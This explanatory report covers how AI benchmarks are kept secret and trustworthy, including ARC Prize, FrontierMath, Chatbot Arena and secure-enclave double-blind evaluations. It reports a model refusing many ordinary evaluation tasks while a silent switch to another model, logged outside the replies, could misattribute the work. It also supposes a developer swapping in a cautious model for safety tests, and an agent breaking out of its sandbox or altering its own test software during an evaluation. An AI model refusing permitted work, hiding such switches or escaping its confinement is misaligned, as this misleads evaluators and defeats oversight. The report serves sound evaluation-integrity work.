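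ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage. If models improve faster on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, developers may have seen the semi-private tasks. But the gap also shrinks when models approach full marks on both sets. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves little room for a gap. In ARC-AGI-3, where the semi-private games are easier, a leak would widen the gap.

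### The offline contest on Kaggle

ARC Prize can keep its private set secret because contestants hand over their programs. It runs the contest on Kaggle without internet access, which rules out any model that needs an API. Since 2025, contestants have had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores on the private tasks.

Because of this secrecy, the contest cannot test the strongest commercial models. ARC Prize reported that in 2025 the best contest entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, while the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%.

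That gap had almost closed by the end of 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each set has 120 tasks, so sampling error could explain the difference between that score and Chen's. Chen's result makes it more plausible that a system can reach such scores without leaked tasks, but it cannot show whether a leak helped any particular commercial model.

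### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, according to Faisal. Keeping the games secret does not show which figure better describes the model.

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness controls which tools a model can use and what information the model keeps between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which written notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions to save space.

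ARC Prize began reporting both scores after a dispute with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material gave a fairer picture. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required a common set-up without special settings.

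| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 with an adapter. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table. The table does not name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

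The amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do also affects its score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. A buyer whose software preserves the model's reasoning would learn more from the adapter score. The standard score is better for comparing how models perform with the same limited memory.

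Evaluators also depend on the developer to supply the model they think they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks. On about 35% of the tasks, the model refused and the system switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the reply, so an evaluator who read only the replies could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators reported the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those that involved both models.

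A model's name can also cover several versions. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, and 88% with much more computing power. The o3-medium version that OpenAI later released scored 53%.

Hiding the test tasks also does not stop a developer from training a model on similar tasks when the format is public. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.2% on that test in July 2026, when GPT-5.6's score was 7.8%. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games with a less familiar format, Opus 5 did no better than two other leading models.

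### No-logging contracts

Under a no-logging contract, often called a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer promises not to keep prompts or replies after the model has responded. If the developer honors this promise, the questions never reach a training set. But an evaluator cannot inspect the developer's servers, and a fault report or backup could preserve a question by accident. A secure enclave would give the evaluator technical proof of some of what it must otherwise take on trust.

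The developer can also change its terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers could not opt out of the rule, which overrode existing no-logging contracts and also applied on other companies' platforms.

ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on those terms, so Fable 5 went on sale without an ARC Prize score, though ARC Prize has since published scores for the model. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing down after complaints from business customers. The company promised a new system that would eventually let it look for misuse without keeping customers' data. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August.

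The contract requirement protected the test in this case because Anthropic announced the change and ARC Prize could refuse. If a developer had kept the prompts without saying so, the requirement would not have revealed it.

### Accounts under another name

An evaluator could open an ordinary customer account under a name the developer does not recognise. The developer would then find it harder to identify the test questions or give them special treatment, such as more computing power. This also checks whether the model the public uses performs as well as the one the developer offers to known evaluators.

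The questions still end up on the developer's servers. If the test has a distinctive public format, such as ARC's grids, a developer could later search its logs for the questions. An anonymous customer also cannot easily negotiate a no-logging contract or test an unreleased model. ARC Prize instead builds personal and contractual relationships with the developers it tests.

### Counting only the first exposure

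A stricter evaluator could count only each developer's first score on a set of questions, because no model from that developer could have learned from an earlier run. SEAL, a group of private tests that the data company Scale AI runs, uses a version of this rule. Truong and colleagues report that SEAL blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API.

The rule has to apply to each developer rather than each model, because prompts sent to an old model can become training data for a new one. This quickly uses up a test. ARC Prize's results table has five dated entries for OpenAI between July and November 2026. If all five had used the same new set of tasks, only the first could count. The evaluator would need new questions for every later release, or would have to stop tracking how a developer's models improve.

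The rule also assumes that companies do not share data. If a cloud platform or a grading model's provider saw the questions during an earlier test, a developer might have received them before its first official exposure.

### Replacing questions on a schedule

Replacing questions limits how long a leaked one is useful. LiveBench, a public test of language models, updates its questions monthly and publishes them after use. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says LiveBench shows that regular updates slow leakage, but rates its protection as only partial. LiveBench also depends on one team's willingness to keep writing new questions.

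If an evaluator replaces only part of a test, the rest stays exposed. For example, if it replaces the oldest sixth of the questions each month, a developer that submits one model in January and another in April will receive half of the January questions again. Replacing every question at once avoids this, but a rise in scores could then mean that the new questions are easier. Evaluators can keep some old questions to compare the two tests, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

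Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing a fixed share of the questions in every round so that outsiders can check their quality. Published questions would no longer count toward scores. They would also adjust scores so that models tested in different rounds remain comparable, which would require good evidence about how hard each round was.

ARC Prize replaces whole tests roughly once a year. It launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, so the test had almost stopped distinguishing the best models within six months. Writing new tasks costs money, which limits how often an evaluator can replace a test.

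A program can produce new questions more cheaply by filling in a template, such as a word problem with blanks for the names and numbers. Truong and colleagues note that this can give every model questions it has not seen. But a developer that receives enough of these questions could work out the template and train its next model on thousands of questions made from it.

### Questions written after the model was trained

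Evaluators can also use questions newer than the model's training data, as *Uncheatable Eval* does with recent text. Truong and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. On problems from the easiest category, the model solved ten out of ten older ones and none of ten recent ones. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, and suggests that the model had memorised some of the older solutions.

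This method requires a reliable date for the end of training. The developer controls that date and can update a model on its servers without changing its name. An evaluator can reduce the risk by testing a fixed version soon after writing the questions. The evaluator must also turn off web search if the questions or their sources are online.

The protection lasts for one round, because sending the new questions through an API exposes them too.

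### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in every file of test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The string is so unusual that this should not remove other documents by mistake.

Filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it and the marker stays with the question. Someone who copies a question into a forum may leave the marker out, and a translation or a discussion of the answer will probably not include it. Encrypting test files before putting them online protects them from automatic collection without a filter, but the evaluator must decrypt the questions before a model can read them.

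An evaluator testing a model through an API could add a marker to each prompt to help the developer exclude the test from its logs or training data. But the marker would also make the questions easy to find for a developer that wanted to keep them, and the model might recognise it and behave differently. The evaluator could instead give the marker to the developer separately and leave it out of the prompts, but then filters would not find it in the logs.

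A marker can also reveal contamination. If a model can complete a secret random string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included a file containing that string. That file might have held only a description of the test, so completing the string does not prove that the model trained on the answers. A model that fails to complete the string may still have trained on copies of the test that lacked it.

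## Running the model where its developer cannot see the questions

An evaluator that tests a model through an API has to send its questions to the developer's servers, and a contract against logging only commits the developer not to keep them. The developer can instead give its software to a neutral body that runs it on hidden data, or load the model into a secure enclave, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition software that developers submit, and in July 2026 it launched a similar but broader programme. The next month, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial language models in an enclave.

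### Face recognition on hidden photographs

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test measures how well commercial programs match photographs of faces. Each company sends NIST a compiled program, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. NIST runs the program on its own machines, so the company never receives the test photographs and does not have to explain how its method works.

In the 2006 test, according to Truong and colleagues, NIST ran every company's program on the same images in the same computing environment. NIST often keeps the images secret even after a test ends, which stops companies from using them to prepare for the next one. It publishes its test protocols, detailed reports and leaderboards, but outsiders can see much less of the individual tasks. Governments and the biometrics industry use the results widely.

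Pascal VOC's organisers thought it safest to run entrants' software themselves, but feared the burden of doing so for everybody. This is easier in face recognition, because every program does much the same job and can use the same interface.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) extends this approach to models that take in both pictures and text. In a road map dated 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access and a useful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on all the datasets. A laboratory with thousands of images that it cannot publish could therefore find out which models interpret them best without running a test itself.

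AITE started with three tasks. In each, the model receives text and an image and replies in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size and scoring method of each test.

| Task | Purpose | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Help to tune tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation | Help to check places where a person's DNA differs from a reference | 10,000 | Average error rate |
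| Public safety event recognition | Spot emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

The three measures penalise mistakes differently. Mean squared error weights large mistakes heavily, so a numerical answer off by two counts four times as much as one off by one. If a model got 10% of the 10,000 genome trials wrong, and the trials were independent, the standard error of its average error rate would be 0.3 percentage points.

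Detection cost combines missed events and false alarms in one figure. Its usual form is

cost = C_miss × P_event × P_miss + C_false × (1 − P_event) × P_false

C_miss and C_false are the costs of a missed event and a false alarm. P_event is the assumed share of images that show an event, and P_miss and P_false are the model's two error rates. Suppose a miss has a cost of 10, a false alarm has a cost of 1, and 1% of images show an event. A model that misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 2% of the other images has a cost of about 0.040. A model that misses 5% of events but raises false alarms on 5% of the other images has a cost of about 0.055, so it ranks lower despite missing far fewer events. If the cost of a miss were high enough, the order would reverse.

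At launch NIST had results from one model, which it listed only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The evaluation period began in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The road map sets out four phases but gives no dates for them:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of extra tests and models, mainly to practise working with outside partners.
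2. It accepts a few more, and concentrates on adding new kinds of task, data and subject.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on handling the volume.
4. It continues to grow and adapts to new needs.

NIST eventually wants a fully automated system with hundreds of tasks. For now, it warns against expecting a score on these tasks to carry over to new data or tasks.

Under AITE's publication rule, NIST posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. This prevents a developer from entering several versions and showing only the best, which is one of the problems that secrecy alone does not solve. The leaderboard will also include measures of uncertainty.

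A hidden dataset can still favour the organisation that provided it. The provider keeps a copy, so if it also develops models, it could train them on the test data. NIST would need to exclude those models from that provider's task, or at least flag their scores.

Any developer can submit a model that fits NIST's interface and rules. NIST promises to protect submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. Open-source models do not need this protection because anyone can download their weights, so the launch gives no evidence on whether the developers of the strongest closed models would accept it.

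### Why developers keep their weights to themselves

According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who steals the weights gets much of that value. The paper also cites national security and the risk of misuse as reasons to guard the weights, possibly even from some of the developer's own staff.

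Some outside evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes safety tests, usually because they have a close relationship with the developer. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

In 2024 Rajore and colleagues proposed "private benchmarking", in which an evaluator tests a model without revealing the questions to the model's owner. When the weights must also stay secret, they considered enclaves and purely cryptographic methods, which compute on encrypted data without special hardware. The projects described below all use enclaves.

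### How an enclave works

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they do not fully trust. An enclave protects against the company reading a customer's data, and against it running a different program from the one the customer asked for and returning false results.

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer puts unique secret numbers into each chip. From these numbers the chip derives a private key, which it can use to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

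When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. The design is meant to ensure that someone who removes the disk or inspects the memory chips finds only encrypted data.

Before sending anything to the enclave, a user needs to know which program is running there. The enclave answers with an attestation report, a signed list of hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the lowest levels of the machine up to the program that will run the test. The user checks the report in three ways:

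- The signature must lead back to the chip's manufacturer.
- The report must contain a random number that the user has just supplied, which rules out an old report.
- The hashes must match those of the software the user expects.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user encrypts data with that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read the data.

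A matching hash proves little if nobody knows what the program does. Outsiders need to be able to build the program from its published source code and get exactly the same hash. The program must also have no way to let people in or data out. An enclave that accepts remote logins, for example, could produce a correct report and then let an administrator change its software.

### Sharing an enclave between a developer and an evaluator

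An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the owner of the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the evaluator also need protection from each other.

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can run a short public program in an enclave that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, and then deletes everything. Both check the attestation report before sending their balances, and each learns only who is richer.

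An AI test is harder because some of the code is secret too. A developer may not want to show how it runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. But each needs to be sure that the other's code will not send its data out of the enclave.

The proposed solution relies on complicated programs being made up of simple operations. Code for running a language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, which it can do using functions from public software libraries. These functions don't connect to the internet. The developer can black out the secret parts of its code while a checking tool confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot send the test questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly what the code does.

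PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the process:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first share a fake model or fake questions in the same format as the real ones.
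4. Each side uploads its code and its model or questions over an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the people both sides agreed on. It then shuts down.

Encryption does not prevent adaptive reuse, so the evaluator still has to limit the number of runs or keep the scores back.

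### Trials with data that was not secret

OpenMined first tried the approval process on a simpler problem. In 2023, researchers wanted to know whether the French video site Dailymotion was promoting sexually suggestive videos. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion put its viewing data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data for developing their code. The company then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the site's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This trial did not need an enclave because only the company's data needed protection.

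In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on the first trial to use material from two parties. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as a rehearsal. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

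With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. With five questions and such a small model, the test gives almost no indication of how much computing time a realistic one would take, but it does show that agreement takes time even when nothing is at stake.

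The rehearsal also let Anthropic read the institute's evaluation code and let the institute see the full design of the model. This did not matter with public material, but it could in a real test.

In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two organizations will study how to test AI systems when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The center plans to use the results in voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on workers' productivity.

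Medicine has a similar problem, because hospitals cannot freely share patient data and companies want to protect their models. MedPerf is the industry group MLCommons' system for testing medical AI. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version that runs in Google's enclaves. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, this version tests models on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code.

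### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small, inexpensive and no longer among Google's most capable, but it was a commercial product. Both its weights and the test questions were secret.

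Two evaluators tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark of how models respond to dangerous requests. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

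Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud service. The machine had an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, both with built-in encryption. In the AILuminate test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators could not see the weights.

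The partners published the method but no score for the model, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out. Trask and colleagues also omit the number of prompts and the running time. They say the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but the figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and they did not measure it in the pilot. They think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

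The pilot shows that a large developer will put a commercial model through this process. Outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is, or to check whether a test in an enclave gives the same result as an ordinary one.

Larger models will need more hardware. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, would take up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange encrypted data throughout the test. The team behind the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about how a model works, even if nobody can read the data.

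### Who still has to be trusted

In theory, if the chips have no serious flaws, an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. Researchers have found several ways to get data out of older enclaves, such as measuring the side effects of a computation or deliberately causing hardware faults. Users also have to trust the chip maker's low-level software, because its source code is secret.

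The Gemini pilot depended on Google more than the theory suggests. Google's parent company also owns DeepMind, so the cloud company that the enclave is supposed to keep out belonged to the same group as the developer. Trask and colleagues disclose three further weaknesses:

- The model ran partly on Google's own secret code. Rewriting it to use only public functions would have taken too much work, so the evaluator could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
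- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party validates the build process.
- Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report.

The unchecked code matters most for the secrecy of the prompts. The approved list is meant to prove that hidden code cannot send data out of the enclave. Here the proof was incomplete, so the evaluators had to trust that Google had not included a function that sent data out, on purpose or by mistake.

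The 2024 rehearsal divided the work between more companies, although it had no secrets to protect.

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five public biology questions | Unreleased prompts from AILuminate and Singapore |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
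| Code | Visible to both sides | Partly hidden and unchecked |

A future test could combine the two by running a commercial model on a cloud that neither side owns and having a third party check the attestation. The developer would have to send its encrypted weights to another company, possibly a competitor. If the enclave failed, the developer would have more to lose than the evaluator, because its weights could leak along with the test questions.

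Even with Google in so many roles, the pilot protected against accidents better than a no-logging contract would. In an enclave, a forgotten log disappears when the machine shuts down, unless the software has sent it elsewhere. Deliberate cheating by a company that runs both the model and the cloud is harder to rule out. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential, and present the enclave as an additional safeguard.

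*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an employer or affiliation. The lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. A review by security specialists outside the project would be stronger evidence that the prompts were safe.

The developer must also approve everything that runs. Beers and Toner note that in all of OpenMined's projects up to 2025, the company being examined could refuse any question. They suggest the law may have to require companies to accept important tests they would rather decline.

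### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

An attestation report identifies the software in the enclave, but it does not show that the weights a developer uploads are the ones its customers use. A developer could submit a more cautious version of its model for a safety test and keep selling the original, and the evaluator would still see a valid report. Nobody has suggested that Google did this.

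Hashes could help here too, because the developer could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them. The enclave would calculate the hash of the file it receives, and the public service would have to prove that it uses a file with the same hash. This is possible in principle because some companies already run models for customers in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). Beers and Toner also mention that OpenMined's software could add checks against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

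Without such proof, an evaluator can compare behaviour. Suppose it sends 1,000 non-secret prompts to the model in the enclave and another 1,000 of the same kind to the public service. If the enclave model gives harmful replies to 2% and the public service to 6%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller difference between two versions could easily go undetected.

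A real difference would not prove that the developer had swapped the model, because a commercial service may filter requests, check replies before showing them or add a system prompt. If the enclave contains only the model, its score could make the product look more dangerous than it is. The evaluator therefore needs to decide in advance whether to test the model or the whole product. If it tests the product, all the relevant parts have to go into the enclave.

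### Tests that need tools or the internet

The prompts in the Gemini pilot suit an enclave well because both the input and the output are text. In many newer tests, the model works as an agent that searches the web, writes programs or operates other software. Every request to an outside website leaves the enclave and can reveal what the test is about.

The evaluator can avoid this by putting everything the model needs inside the enclave, such as a code repository and the programs to run it for a programming task, or a saved collection of web pages for a research task. But the model then cannot look up anything the evaluator did not think to include, so the test is a weaker measure of how well it would do on the open internet.

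Agents also make approval harder. Two parties can review a fixed program before it runs, but an agent writes new programs during the test, and nobody can approve those in advance. The enclave would have to confine those programs to a closed area with no access to the network, the weights or the answers. Trask and colleagues have not tried this, but they see a possible advantage for tests of hacking ability. If a model altered its weights, the test software or the closed area it works in, the enclave's hash would no longer match, and the test would stop at once.

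That would require more than the checks they describe in detail, which record each layer of software as it loads. A model that broke out of its closed area an hour into a test would be changing software that had already passed those checks. To catch it, the enclave would have to repeat the measurements during the test and distinguish an attack from the files and programs that an agent normally creates as it works.

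## Who owns the test, who pays and which scores are published

An enclave can stop a developer from reading an evaluator's questions, but it does not change who paid for them, who owns them or who decides which scores are published. OpenAI paid for and owned a secret mathematics test, and announced a record score on it before most of the test's contributors knew of OpenAI's involvement. On Chatbot Arena, where users write new questions every day, large companies privately tested many versions of a model without having to publish all the scores.

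### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the test signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems or type them into shared online editors. The post suggests that most of them believed only Epoch would ever run the test.

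On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Epoch did not explain in the new version that OpenAI could read the problems, and confirmed this only in January 2025, in reply to the LessWrong post.

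Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, even unwelcome ones, as an independent evaluator should be able to. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so OpenAI was the only ranked company that could practise on the questions.

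Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who paid and what OpenAI could see. Epoch later clarified that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, had asked for it before the November announcement and had got it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had told only some of them.

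OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The agreement did not obviously stop it from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset and had run its own test of o3 on it. Several people who commented on the LessWrong post thought that choosing between versions this way mattered more than training, because OpenAI could test on the same problems without a submission limit and use each result to decide what to try next. If Epoch had held the answers and scored only finished models, OpenAI would have learned much less.

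There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Glazer believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model independently. Epoch's failure was to let contributors and readers assume an arrangement that did not exist. In its defence, hard original problems are expensive to commission, and it had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI.

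### How OpenAI's models did on the holdout problems

Besiroglu said in his apology that Epoch had a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, that let it check scores independently. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody outside the company had checked it on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch then clarified that OpenAI would receive the text of the 50 holdout problems, but not the solutions.

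OpenAI later paid for a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI by then had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. "Held out" therefore covers both the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 that Epoch shared without solutions and the 20 in Tier 4 that it did not share at all.

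The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, either of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
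| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

OpenAI's models did worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had than on the others. They should have done better on those 28 if they had learned the solutions. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result.

The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the others, which could hide a moderate advantage from having the other solutions. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The three Tier 4 rows are not independent evidence either way, because successive models mostly solve the same problems. A model from a company that had seen neither group, such as Google or Anthropic, would be a useful control. If those companies' models also did much better on the held-out problems, those problems would almost certainly be easier.

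On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap is in the direction that overfitting would predict. Epoch correctly calls it statistically insignificant, since the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points. But with that much uncertainty, the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 points, and 53 problems are too few to settle the matter.

The Tier 4 holdout has also become less secret with use. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the 20 problems passed through OpenAI's servers.

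Epoch AI replaced this version of the test in June 2026. It now states beside the scores in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no answer key to protect. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of individual games. On the site's scale, leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

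P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that companies could enter several versions of a model under false names and did not have to publish the results. Academic laboratories had no such versions, while Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March.

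Several employees of Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, helped write the paper. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival models. They disclose this, and much of the evidence is in public data, but they were a party to the dispute.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It said large companies tested more models because they built more. It counted nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere versions on the main leaderboard and say that Cohere, which had never tested privately before, entered them for the study.

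### How much the choice of version is worth

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere image model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. But this supports the researchers' argument, because if chance alone can move a model past four others, a company that can enter the same model repeatedly and keep the best score has an advantage.

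The advantage shrinks as the number of votes grows, because more votes make each score less noisy. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would on average look about 22 points better than it was. Arena's calculated gain of about 11 points for 50 versions is compatible with this, because it was based on more votes (3,000).

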